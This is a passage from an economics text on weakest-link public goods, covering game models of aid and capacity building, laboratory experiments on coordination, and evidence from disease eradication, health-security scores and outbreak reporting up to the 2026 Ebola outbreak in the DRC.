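Weaker-link goods allow more gradual substitution, because a larger contribution partly makes up for a smaller one. Arce and Sandler's examples include pest eradication and protection against computer viruses, and *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) models the prevention of invasive species as a weaker-link good too. In one of Arce and Sandler's games, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The first country's payoff comes first in each cell.

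| | Other gives 0 | Other gives 1 | Other gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives 0** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Gives 1** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 4.5, 2.5 |
| **Gives 2** | −0.5, 3.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

A country does best to give 1 if the other gives nothing, and to give nothing if the other gives 1. So unless the countries choose at random, one gives 1 and the other free rides in every equilibrium, though both would be better off if each gave 2. A country may therefore contribute nothing to a weaker-link good even if it has the money and ability to contribute and cares about the good as much as anyone, because it expects the other country to contribute. In a second game, where the value of additional units falls more slowly, there are equilibria with matching contributions and equilibria with free riding.

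Lowering the recipient's costs can change who contributes. Arce and Sandler show that if one country's cost per unit falls from 2 to 1, the equilibrium in which the other country contributes alone disappears. In the remaining equilibria, either the low-cost country gives 1 and the other nothing, or the low-cost country gives 2 and the other gives 1. If a training programme caused the fall in cost, a donor that had been contributing alone, for a payoff of 1, would get 3 or 4.5 (before paying for the programme). With a strict weakest-link good, the donor would have to match any increase in the recipient's contribution.

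They also describe an arrangement that needs no money. A treaty body privately tells each country how much to give. One time in three it asks both for 2 units. Otherwise it asks one, chosen at random, for 2 and the other for 1. A country asked for 2 doesn't know whether the other will give 1 or 2. If everyone obeys, each country gets 3.67 on average, more than even the free rider gets without the treaty. But a real treaty seems unlikely to rely on this, because a country asked for 2 does equally well on average by giving 2, 1 or nothing, so a small change in the payoffs could make it disobey.

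### Penalties and exclusion

A donor that can punish may not need to pay. Building the third metre costs B a net 1, so B will build it to avoid any fine above 1. A's payoff is then 15, compared with 14 when A pays B, so the fine is cheaper for A than assistance if enforcing it costs A less than 1. However, A has no reason to stop at 3 metres. With a fine above 4, A could force B to build the 4 metres that A wants. Compared with the original 2-metre dyke, A would gain 4 and B would lose 4, so the two together would be no better off.

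Varian recommends that courts penalise failures under a negligence rule rather than strict liability. Under strict liability, one party must compensate the other for any failure, however careful it was. The other party then has no reason to prevent failures, so the rule fails for a weakest-link good, which needs care from both. Under a negligence rule, the court sets a standard of care at the level that is best for the two parties jointly, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. If one party meets the standard, the other does best to meet it too. Both parties also know from the standard what to expect of each other, which makes the worse equilibria less likely.

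Countries seldom have a court with such powers, but they can refuse to trade with a country or accept its flights, as aviation regulators and the members of the ozone treaty have done. Caparrós and Finus contrast public-good agreements with trade agreements that impose tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders have a reason to stay out of a public-good agreement because they benefit as it grows, whereas a growing tariff agreement leaves them worse off, and in most models every country joins it. Tying a public good to trade can give a reluctant country a similar reason to take part.

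Exclusion suits a donor mainly when the donor itself would lose little from it. If A would lose trade worth 2 by excluding B, A would rather pay B 1, and B has little reason to believe a threat of exclusion. If several countries have to impose the exclusion together, each would prefer the others to give up their trade, so the free-rider problem among donors returns. A trade ban also does not keep the sea out if B still refuses to build. Exclusion directly protects the country imposing it only where contact itself is the danger, as with an agricultural pest.

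Penalties and exclusion do little to help a recipient that can't contribute. A fine leaves the islander who has run out of money with even less to spend on the dyke. The islander with high costs will build the third metre if the fine is above 2, but at three times the normal cost, when training might have removed the extra cost. With an unwilling recipient, the donor can combine a threat of exclusion with a payment. If exclusion would cost B 0.6, B will build the third metre for a payment of 0.4 instead of 1.

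## Laboratory experiments on aid and help in weakest-link games

In the two-country models, a donor gains only if the recipient spends the aid as predicted and both countries then settle on the best equilibrium. Data on real aid rarely allow a direct test of this, so Lei and colleagues had students play the game for money.

The experiment ran from March 2004 to March 2005 with 140 students at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each of whom played 30 rounds with an anonymous partner. Each pair had 10 units to spend per round, split 6.25 to 3.75 in some sessions (mild inequality) and 8.25 to 1.75 in others (strong inequality). Both players could first make a gift to the other, and then each chose how much to contribute, as in the model. Some sessions allowed only income transfers, some only in-kind transfers, and some let the giver choose each time. Nobody could attach conditions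 to a gift.

Players contributed in whole units, so the predictions differ slightly from those of the continuous model. In every session, the best equilibrium had a public good level of 3, with a payoff of 27 for the donor and 25 for the recipient. To reach it, the donor had to give the recipient 1 unit under mild inequality and 3 units under strong inequality. Cash and in-kind gifts should have worked equally well, according to the neutrality result.

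The table shows averages for rounds 11 to 30, after the players had some time to learn. The last column shows the best equilibrium if nobody gives anything, calculated from the experiment's payoffs.

| | Income transfers | In-kind transfers | Donor could choose | Predicted with aid | Best equilibrium without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild inequality: level of the good | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 | 3 | 2 |
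| Donor's payoff | 23.5 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27 | 25 |
| Recipient's payoff | 22.0 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 25 | 19 |
| Strong inequality: level of the good | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 | 3 | 1 |
| Donor's payoff | 23.8 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 27 | 19 |
| Recipient's payoff | 22.0 | 23.1 | 24.2 | 25 | 9 |

Neutrality failed, as cash did better than in-kind gifts under mild inequality and worse under strong inequality. The difference was about 0.3 units of the good in both cases, once Lei and colleagues allowed for the size of the gifts. Most of the shortfall arose after the gifts, when the players decided on their contributions. Donors had given close to the theoretical amounts. After subtracting what recipients gave back, they gave about 0.9 units when the theoretical amount was 1, and 2.7 to 2.8 when it was 3.

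### Mismatched contributions and aid spent on other things

Lei and colleagues trace the shortfall to two causes. Players sometimes contributed more than their partner, which wasted the excess, and sometimes consumed more than they would in the best equilibrium. Under mild inequality, in-kind gifts led to about 0.3 units more waste per round than cash gifts did. This may be because both players have the same target after a cash gift, contributing 3 units to their own side, whereas after an in-kind gift of 1 unit the donor must contribute 3 and the recipient 2.

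Under strong inequality, a donor who gives 3 units in kind provides the recipient's entire contribution. The recipient has nothing left to decide, so cash loses its advantage in avoiding mismatches. Recipients can still spend 3 units of cash on something else, and they consumed about 0.3 units more per round with cash than with in-kind gifts.

Lei and colleagues describe this as a tendency to consume aid meant for the public good. However, a recipient who keeps one unit too many usually ends up with a lower payoff. If the donor contributes 3 and the recipient only 2, the recipient's payoff falls from 25 to 22 (and the donor's from 27 to 20). Keeping the unit makes sense only if the recipient expects the donor to contribute just 2. Recipients may therefore have overconsumed partly out of mistrust rather than greed, and the experiment can't distinguish the two motives.

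Donors also gained much more from aid under strong inequality, where the models predict a large gain. They earned 24 to 26, when they could have earned at most 19 without giving. Under mild inequality they earned 22 to 23.5, less than the 25 they would have earned in the best equilibrium without aid. Lei and colleagues ran no sessions without aid, and players might well have missed that equilibrium too. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that donors who are only slightly richer than their recipients have little to gain from aid and a lot to lose from bad coordination.

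### Donors prefer to give in kind

Donors who could choose between cash and in-kind aid usually gave in kind. Under mild inequality they gave in kind 212 times and in cash 67 times, and under strong inequality 264 times and 34 times. In-kind aid was the better choice under strong inequality. Under mild inequality it lowered the amount of the public good by about 0.24 units and the pair's joint payoff by about 6 per cent, yet donors still chose it about three times in four in the last 20 rounds. Lei and colleagues suspect that donors simply liked to control how the recipient used the aid.

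The reversal between the two levels of inequality should be read with some caution, because it depends on 28 pairs in one case and 22 in the other, and the paper reports no test of the difference between cash and in-kind gifts that counts each pair only once. The estimate for donors who could choose under strong inequality is especially weak, because they made only nine cash gifts after round 10. However, Lei and colleagues ran two more sessions under strong inequality in which players changed partners every round, and the results were consistent with the main ones.

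### Help that the donor can withdraw

Neither kind of gift in this experiment was capacity building. Brandts, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Stand by Me*, came closer by letting an able player lower the costs of weaker ones. Students at the University of Valencia formed imaginary firms of four workers. In each round, every worker chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − (cost per hour × own effort) + (bonus rate × lowest effort in the firm)

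One able worker had a cost of 1 per hour, and the other three had a cost of 9. The bonus rate was 8 for the first ten rounds, so the weaker workers earned the most by making no effort, whatever the others did. By round 10, the lowest effort in every firm was zero. The rate then rose to 14 for the last 20 rounds. At that rate, if all four worked 40 hours, the able worker would earn 720 and the others 400 each, compared with 200 each if nobody worked.

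Getting there from zero was difficult because a weaker worker who put in 40 hours while a colleague did nothing would lose 160. If the only options were 0 and 40 hours, a weaker worker should have chosen 40 only if there was more than a 64 per cent chance that all the others would too, while the threshold for the able worker was 7 per cent.

Each unit of help lowered the cost of effort by 1 for each of the three weaker workers and raised it by 3 for the able worker. Two units gave everyone a cost of 7, and the weaker workers then needed only an even chance that the others would work harder to make working harder worthwhile. Help didn't change the firm's total costs when everyone made the same effort, so it could benefit the firm only by getting people to work more.

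Brandts and colleagues compared four arrangements for rounds 11 to 30. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the figures for the last ten rounds in brackets.

| Arrangement | Firms | Able worker | Each weaker worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help possible | 20 | 455 (476) | 264 (288) |
| Able worker sets help every round | 39 | 350 (377) | 278 (302) |
| Experimenters set everyone's cost at 7 | 20 | 350 (381) | 348 (383) |
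| Able worker sets help for ten rounds at a time | 20 | 413 (467) | 348 (377) |

When able workers could change their help every round, they gave some help in 70 per cent of rounds, but the lowest effort in their firms was no higher than in firms where help was impossible. The able workers earned about 100 less per round, and their colleagues gained almost nothing.

Frequent changes in the level of help seem to have caused the trouble. The typical able worker changed it six times in 20 rounds, and cuts came mostly when effort was rising. A cut reduced the weaker workers' lowest effort by almost three times as much as an increase raised it. When able workers cut help, 93 per cent of them kept their own effort the same or increased it, which suggests that they expected their colleagues to carry on as before.

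Poor performance could also have caused the frequent changes rather than resulted from them. Brandts and colleagues therefore added the version in which the able worker had to keep the same level of help for ten rounds. In the last ten rounds, the lowest effort was significantly higher than with adjustable help or with none, although the average amount of help was only slightly larger than when it was adjustable (1.40 units instead of 1.21). Twelve firms had reached 40 hours by round 20. In four of them, the able worker then cut help for the final block, but every worker in those firms still chose 40 hours from round 22 onwards. Four firms is a small sample, but the result fits the explanation that help can end safely once everyone is used to the better outcome.

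A learning model that Brandts and colleagues fitted to the data supports the same explanation. It reproduces the failure of adjustable help only if able workers overestimate how quickly their colleagues learn from experience. Adding a desire among weaker workers to punish cuts in help doesn't improve the fit.

### Who gained from the commitment

The result gives less support to the argument that aid benefits the donor. When help was fixed for ten rounds at a time, the four workers together earned about 19 per cent more in the last ten rounds than workers in firms without help, but the weaker workers received all of the gain. The able worker earned 467, compared with 476 without help, a difference that is not statistically significant. A selfish donor would have had no clear reason to commit to helping. The experimenters also imposed the commitment, so we don't know whether donors would have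 chosen it.

Targeting help didn't make much difference either. Brandts and colleagues noticed that a single low-effort worker often held back a struggling firm, so they let the able worker give different amounts of help to different colleagues. The lowest effort rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

They also tested help in which the able worker did part of the others' work, much like an in-kind transfer. One unit of this help put 10 hours into each colleague's task, and each hour cost 9, the same as when the colleagues did the work themselves. When able workers could change the help every round, the average lowest effort, including the hours they supplied, stayed below 5. Able workers reversed 18 of 23 increases in the next round and never kept the help going for more than three rounds. Every time they cut it, the lowest effort fell back to zero. When they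 had to commit for ten rounds, the lowest effort settled at around 20, far higher than when they could change the help every round but not significantly different from the result in firms where nobody could help.

Commitment was therefore necessary for help to be useful in these experiments, but not always sufficient. The type of help that worked was the one that made the recipients' own effort cheaper.

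### When nobody knows what level is enough

Players in both experiments could see from their payoffs what level to aim for, but real contributors may know only that too little effort somewhere will cause a disaster. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied this problem with 580 students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten.

Each student had 20 tokens. Contributing 15 meant giving up €3.50, though every token contributed also paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the weakest-link version, everyone lost €15 unless all ten students contributed at least a threshold amount. The threshold was 15 tokens in some groups, and in others it was a random number from 14 to 16 or from 10 to 20, which the students learned only after they had decided. In the summation version, the group's total had to reach ten times the threshold. Groups first played without communication,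 and new groups then played after everyone had made a public, non-binding pledge.

With pledges, groups facing a weakest-link threshold of exactly 15 reached it 90 per cent of the time. The average chance of success fell to 46 per cent with the narrow range and 15 per cent with the wide one. For summation, the corresponding figures were 60, 74 and 50 per cent, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

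Average contributions to the weakest-link good barely changed, but the damage came from a minority who gave little. With the wide range, 17 per cent of students gave fewer than 15 tokens and 5 per cent gave nothing. If each of ten people has a 5 per cent chance of giving nothing, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent, which matches the 40 per cent of groups in which somebody gave less than any possible threshold.

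This result differed from what the theory suggested. With the wide range, the summation game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, while the weakest-link game has an equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20. Having many equilibria seems to have made agreement harder. The summation finding is less secure than the weakest-link finding, because similar experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had found that an uncertain threshold made groups much less likely to reach a required total. Students in those experiments contributed only about half of what they had pledged, whereas the Vienna students mostly kept their pledges.

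Pledges were free and helped a great deal. Without them, groups reached the known weakest-link threshold only 30 per cent of the time, and their chance of reaching the threshold was 2 per cent with the wide range. The round without pledges always came first, so practice could explain part of the improvement, but the students received no feedback between rounds.

Carlsson and colleagues gave all players the same resources and allowed no transfers. They suggest that unequal players might need transfers even if everyone knew the threshold. Their experiment points to a further difficulty for donors, who must decide how far to raise the weakest contributor. An agreed standard might help by giving everyone the same target, but the target could still be too low.

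### Rewarding those who contributed

Donors in these experiments could not make payments conditional on what the recipient had done, although an unwilling recipient may respond only to conditional payments. In *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025), players could reward each other after they had contributed.

Students in Maastricht played ten games in groups of five, with new groups for each game. Each student had 60 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a fund, which was worth ten times the smallest contribution. In the control games, the five divided the fund equally. In the others, a randomly chosen member proposed a division and a majority had to approve it. If the vote failed, there was a new proposal.

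Contributions over the ten games averaged about 38 tokens with bargaining and 17 when the fund was divided equally. Groups achieved 60 per cent of the highest possible total payoff with bargaining and 43 per cent without it. Contributions started at similar levels in both kinds of game, so the students don't seem to have foreseen the effect. They learned it from the divisions that groups approved, in which members received about 1.75 tokens more from the fund for each extra token they contributed.

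The effect disappeared when players could not see what each member had contributed. It also depended on who made the proposals. Members who had contributed at least the group's median rewarded contributions more strongly, and they made 75 per cent of the proposals that passed. In another version, players could endorse fellow members as proposers. Contributions rose in half of those sessions and fell in the rest, and they tended to end higher where endorsements had favoured high contributors.

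Bargaining moved money towards those who had contributed the most, so this result is not evidence for helping the weakest. Rewarding high contributors worked because everyone had the same 60 tokens, so a low contribution was a choice. Baranski and colleagues leave the case of unequal ability to later research.

The group could also withhold the fund from a low contributor, which is not possible with a global public good. The closest equivalent would be a side payment that depends on performance, which the donor would have to be able to observe.

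### What the experiments can show about states and firms

Lei and colleagues paid participants small but not trivial sums, averaging NZ$20.42 for about two hours when the adult minimum wage in New Zealand was NZ$9 an hour. They say they aimed to test a mathematical theory, and accept that their design leaves out the complexities of international politics. Brandts and colleagues also warn that generalising from the laboratory to managers' decisions is risky.

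The experiments are most informative where they contradict a prediction. The experimenters set the payoffs and explained the rules, so the students had the incentives that the theory describes. If an income transfer of the right size still doesn't produce the predicted amount of the public good in such a simple setting, a government can't count on incentives alone to produce it in a more complicated one. The exact size of the shortfall and the point at which in-kind gifts overtake cash don't generalize in this way.

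Several features of the design favoured one type of aid or another. The unrealistically high α of two thirds favoured cash. In-kind gifts cost donors no more than contributions on their own side, and they always worked, whereas real donors may send equipment that nobody can repair.

The students also had more practice than governments usually get. In the first ten rounds, donors' gifts were generally far from the predicted amounts, and Lei and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis. A state that sets up an aid programme for a new danger may be as inexperienced as a player in round 1.

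Donors in these experiments could not free ride on one another. The pairs in New Zealand had only one rich player each, and Brandts and colleagues allowed only one worker per firm to help, so that the workers would not have to settle who should do it. Recipients also could not use their new ability to harm the donor, whereas a firm that trains a competitor, or a state that trains a rival, may lose business or security as a result.

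## Case evidence from disease surveillance and eradication

Donors who helped eradicate smallpox got back far more than they paid, because they could stop vaccinating once the virus was gone everywhere. As long as it circulated anywhere, it could return to any country, so even countries that had long been free of it went on vaccinating. Clearing it from all countries but one would have saved many lives, but the last country could have reinfected the others, so none of them could have safely stopped vaccinating.

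The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* puts the annual benefit to developing countries at 1.5 million deaths avoided and about $1,070 million. Industrialised countries save about $350 million a year on vaccination alone. The campaign, which began in 1967, is usually estimated to have cost about $300 million, of which about a third was foreign aid. On these figures, industrialised countries' savings covered the aid in under four months. The United States, one of the main donors, saves the total of its contributions every 26 days, according to *New approaches to measles eradication, with special reference to Africa*.

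That is a return of about 14 times the contribution every year. A donor that gains this much would benefit from paying even if the others gave nothing, so free riding among donors is much less of a threat than it would be for a programme that barely pays for itself.

The infected countries also needed help mobilising their existing health workers more than they needed money. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* relies mainly on the account of Donald Henderson, who directed WHO's campaign. He reports that these countries bore most of the cost themselves but, with few exceptions, spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. He had found many unproductive health workers in remote areas, and a comparatively small input was enough to mobilise them. The assistance therefore worked more like a training programme that lowers the recipient's costs than like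 an income transfer. However, Henderson was judging his own programme, and the recipients were willing because it was their own citizens who were dying.

Eradicating Guinea worm disease wouldn't save rich donor countries money at home, because the disease doesn't occur there. The campaign against it has still come close to success with foreign help, so donors sometimes pay without expecting such savings.

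### Polio and the last few countries

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, which began in 1988, has reduced polio by more than 99 per cent but has not eradicated it. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* reports that doctors had diagnosed 27 cases of wild polio in 2016, all in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Nigeria. Eradication would cost another $1.5 billion, or about $18 million for each case averted. The figure per case leaves out most of the benefit, because spending on the last cases also prevents the virus from returning to countries that have eliminated it. The same review estimates that eradication would save $40–50 billion or more between 1988 and 2035.

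A shortage of money slowed the polio eradication programme. Before 2012 it drew up short-term budgets based largely on the contributions it expected, and *Polio health economics* describes chronic funding gaps. But the last countries with polio also faced obstacles that more money could not remove. In 2003 Kano and other states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from Nigeria to polio-free countries. In 2012 militant commanders in Pakistan's tribal areas banned vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Gunmen have killed vaccinators in both Pakistan and Afghanistan. Nigeria eventually stopped wild polio, but Pakistan and Afghanistan were still reporting cases in 2025.

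The distinction between unable and unwilling recipients does not quite fit these cases, because the government that received the aid was often willing, while the people who controlled the territory, or the parents living there, were not. A donor can offer to pay a government for results, but the government may have no way to deliver them. The Pakistani commanders had no particular quarrel with the vaccine, but they knew that foreigners wanted the vaccination to go ahead and understood that this gave them, as the weakest link, bargaining power.

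Governments also had reasons to be reluctant. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* summarises the argument critics made in 2006 that poor countries had to make huge efforts to absorb the programme's resources, at the expense of other health work. The critics wanted to handle polio through ordinary immunisation once the world had 500 cases a year or fewer. That preference is reasonable for a country with few polio cases and many deaths from measles or malaria, but it would have left every other country exposed to polio.

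### What the Regulations require

Disease surveillance is the standard example of a weakest-link good. Unlike eradication, it has no clear end point, because a new outbreak can begin at any time. The main international rules are the International Health Regulations, whose 2005 revision took effect in 2007. They require each country to build core capacities to detect and respond to outbreaks, which depends on its ability. They also require it to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency, which depends on its willingness to report.

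The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties but include no penalty for ignoring them. Angulo, Cassell and colleagues (2017) note in *Progress and Opportunities for Strengthening Global Health Security* that almost two thirds of member states reported in 2014 that they did not comply. Countries assessed themselves, and critics doubted that their answers were comparable.

After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, WHO adopted the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). A country volunteers, its ministries consult each other, and a team of foreign experts assesses it. The first edition has 48 indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories, surveillance and risk communication. Each indicator is scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustained capacity), with 4 meaning demonstrated capacity. According to *Governing and Measuring Health Security*, more than 100 countries, most of them low- and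 middle-income, had completed an evaluation by 2021.

Scores are mostly low. In a sample of 55 countries, *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* reports a median below 4 on 43 of the 48 indicators. Poorer countries also score lower. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) expresses each score as a percentage of the maximum and reports medians of 75 per cent for high-income countries, 37 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 30 per cent for low-income countries, though the sample included only two low-income countries.

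### Paying for preparedness

Donor governments send much of their assistance directly to recipients, as the United States did for decades through its aid agency, USAID, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Since 2022, donors have also been able to give through the Pandemic Fund, a pooled fund hosted by the World Bank. By February 2023 it had pledges of $1.6 billion from 25 donors. *Strategic Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness* (Fan, Smitham and colleagues, 2023) reports that countries expressed interest in more than $5.5 billion of support in the Fund's first round, which was capped at $300 million.

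How much the world needs to spend is very uncertain. The lowest estimate Fan and colleagues list is $1.6 billion a year to improve capacities in 139 low- and middle-income countries. The highest is $20–50 billion a year, after an initial $85–130 billion over two years. Another estimate is $124 billion over five years to reach demonstrated capacity on the JEE indicators. These estimates cover different things, but the first round of grants was small compared with any of them.

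The Fund asks recipients and their partners to contribute as well. It reported in early 2025 that its grants of $885 million had attracted about $6 billion more for projects in 75 countries. The grants may not have caused all of this extra spending, because a government can count a laboratory it had already planned as co-financing. Similarly, the recipient in the two-country model can cut its own contribution when the donor gives in kind. Working out how much the grants added would require knowing what the partners would have spent without them.

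Responding to a large outbreak also draws on the same money as preparedness. When Ebola spread in central Africa in 2026, the Fund made as much as $220.6 million available, allAfrica reported. About four fifths was to come from speeding up and redirecting countries' existing project grants. The money could still go to laboratories and surveillance, but for an emergency already in progress.

### Whether money raises scores

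Boyce, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Assistance for Health Security*, tested whether assistance improved capacity in 59 countries, none of them rich. For each area of capacity, they sorted the countries into four groups by score. They estimated how money received in the year of the evaluation, or one or two years earlier, affected a country's chance of being in a higher-scoring group, controlling for population, GDP, region and year.

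Boyce and colleagues found that more funding was associated with higher scores for controlling animal-borne diseases in the same year, and for legislation, laboratories, workforce and risk communication a year later. In risk communication, the estimated probability of moving up a group was 54 per cent for a country at the lower quartile of funding and 70 per cent for one at the upper quartile. The uncertainty was large, with ranges of 32 to 83 per cent and 45 to 91 per cent. Two years after funding, larger amounts were associated with lower scores for laboratories and emergency response. The study found no measurable effect on surveillance or on the overall score.

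This is weak support for the claim that aid builds capacity, and no support for the claim that it builds surveillance capacity. It also isn't good evidence that such aid fails. Donors may send the most money to countries whose systems are in trouble, which would hide any benefit. Boyce and colleagues made 39 estimates, so a few would probably look strong by chance. Their data leave out in-kind contributions, the form of help that usually performs best in the two-country models, and they excluded several countries at war, where detection is hardest.

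### Whether scores predict anything

Raising a country's JEE score is useful only if the score reflects how the country fares in an outbreak. Jain and colleagues compared the scores of 91 countries with their deaths from communicable diseases in 2019 and, later, from COVID-19. After adjusting for age, wealth, access to health care and other differences, they found that each extra percentage point on the JEE was associated with about 3 per cent fewer deaths from communicable diseases. Countries with higher scores had more recorded COVID-19 deaths after three months, and scores had no significant relationship with deaths after six or twelve. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* reports much the same result for 96 countries.

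Part of the explanation may be that countries with poor testing recorded fewer of their deaths. In April 2020, the United States had carried out almost 4 million tests and Nigeria fewer than 7,000. Jain and colleagues also point out that the JEE checks whether a system exists, but provides little evidence of whether it can grow quickly enough for a pandemic. They think the JEE may work better for small outbreaks of known diseases, though even this is uncertain, because deaths from diseases such as tuberculosis depend on much besides a country's ability to handle an outbreak.

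For a donor abroad, the important outcome is whether disease crosses borders. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of the years 2010 to 2016 that linked a 10 per cent rise in capacity scores to 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease events. This is the most encouraging of these results, and poor detection in weak countries should have weakened the link by hiding some of their events. But other advantages of high-scoring countries, such as wealth, could explain part of it. None of these studies measured how soon a country noticed an outbreak, which is the main thing surveillance is supposed to improve.

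### Why a capable country may stay silent

A country that can detect an outbreak may still prefer not to report it. Hotels in China lost 80 per cent of their guests during the 2003 SARS outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. Fear of the disease would have caused some of that loss whatever the government had reported, whereas other governments impose travel bans in response to the report.

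In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus within a week of noticing a rise in cases. They notified WHO immediately, which gave other countries time to prepare, as *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* describes. The United Kingdom then banned flights from the region, and many other countries followed. *The End of the Beginning?* reports that the bans had severe economic consequences, especially for tourism, and that patients in the region were often the last to receive vaccines based on the data their countries had shared. The United Kingdom lifted its ban on 15 December, when the variant was already dominant there, according to *Omicron*.

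Uganda had a similar experience in 2026. *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan* records a rise in its self-assessed health security score from 50 per cent in 2017 to 60 per cent in 2021. When Ebola arrived from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Uganda reported it openly. It had 20 cases and two deaths, with no new case after 21 June, and all 836 people who had been in contact with patients completed their monitoring, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026).

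The United States nevertheless barred foreigners who had recently been in Uganda, the DRC or South Sudan, and the restriction was still in place in late July. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, argued in its *Statement on United States (US) Travel Restrictions* that broad bans discourage transparency and push travellers onto unmonitored routes. Its director, Jean Kaseya, said countries should not be "punished" for reporting, according to NDTV's *Ebola Travel Restrictions On Uganda Should End, Says Africa CDC*.

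These cases show that reporting an outbreak can harm a country, but the countries did report, so the cases are not evidence that bans discourage reporting. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) comes closer to testing that, using reports of meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported the disease. After another large outbreak in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting increased among countries that had not reported before. Countries seem to have responded to both the penalty and the reward, though the study covers only two such events and the true number of outbreaks is unknown.

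Capacity building doesn't improve this balance and may worsen it. A country that can't identify a new virus has nothing to report and attracts no ban, but with a better laboratory it finds more outbreaks to declare. A donor that pays for the laboratory may therefore also need to promise the country vaccines, money or open borders if it reports outbreaks.

### New rules and less money

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, is an attempt at a bargain of this kind. Under its annex on access and benefit sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. But the annex is unfinished, and countries can't sign or ratify the Agreement without it. In spring 2026 the negotiators asked for more time, until May 2027 or an earlier special session,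 according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

Another round of talks in July ended without consensus. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Without knowing which company used a sequence, nobody could make that company share the benefits, and poorer countries would be sharing their data with no guarantee of vaccines in return.

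Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 create a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, and a mechanism to coordinate funding for core capacities in poorer countries. The United States rejected the amendments and left WHO in January 2026. It also dismantled USAID and cut foreign aid. Its total aid to the DRC fell from $1.4 billion in 2024 to $431 million in 2025 and $21 million in the first part of 2026, according to figures from *The Guardian* repeated in Attack of the Fanboy's *Professor Kavanagh watched US aid to the DRC fall* (2026). These sums cover much more than disease surveillance.

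The DRC then had a very large Ebola outbreak, which it detected late. The first known patients fell ill around 24 April 2026. Health officials alerted WHO to a cluster of unexplained deaths 11 days later, on 5 May, and declared an Ebola outbreak on 15 May, after 21 days. By then they knew of 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths (Straight Arrow, *How Congo’s latest Ebola outbreak unfolded*). By 26 August there had been 5,794 confirmed cases and 2,786 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). The true number of infections may be three times the official count (Cullinan, *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*, 2026).

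The aid cuts are one possible reason for the delay. USAID used to help move samples from remote areas to laboratories, and US funds paid for training in storing and shipping them. In 2026 samples reached Kinshasa late, and some had degraded because they were shipped improperly. WXXI News' *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak* (2026) quotes former USAID staff, one of whom partly blames the cuts for the outbreak spreading undetected for so long. These former staff know the work well, but they are also defending programmes they used to run.

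Another explanation is that the outbreak was of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, and the standard field test detects only the usual one. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* describes how a health worker's samples tested negative while the virus continued to spread, possibly two to three months after it first passed from animals to people. Donors had concentrated on tests for the more common species. Armed conflict in the region also made travel difficult.

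These causes probably made each other worse. Because the field test could not identify the virus, confirmation depended on getting samples to Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away. US aid used to support transport. But nobody quoted in these accounts estimates how many days of delay the cuts added, and Straight Arrow, after interviewing former officials and health workers, concluded that the direct effect was still unclear. A proper estimate would have to compare how detection times changed after the cuts in countries that lost more aid and countries that lost less.

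### Whether surveillance is a weakest-link good

One country may detect an outbreak that another misses, although Sandler classes surveillance as a weakest-link good. A Congolese man who had travelled to Kampala died there on 14 May, the day that sequencing in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus. Ugandan tests confirmed his infection within about two days, so the world would have learned of the outbreak at almost the same time even if the Kinshasa laboratory had failed. *Beyond Ebola Virus in the Largest Documented Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* reports that French doctors later diagnosed a case in someone returning from a humanitarian mission.

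A simple example shows what this means for donors. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to begin in any of three countries, which would detect it on their own after 1, 3 and 10 weeks. If the country where it begins hasn't detected it by week 6, someone abroad finds an exported case that week. The outbreak starts with one case, and the number doubles every week.

| Help given | Average delay before anyone detects the outbreak | Average number of cases by then |
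|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 weeks | 24.7 |
| Slowest country improves from 10 weeks to 7 | 3.3 weeks | 24.7 |
| Slowest country improves from 10 weeks to 4 | 2.7 weeks | 8.7 |
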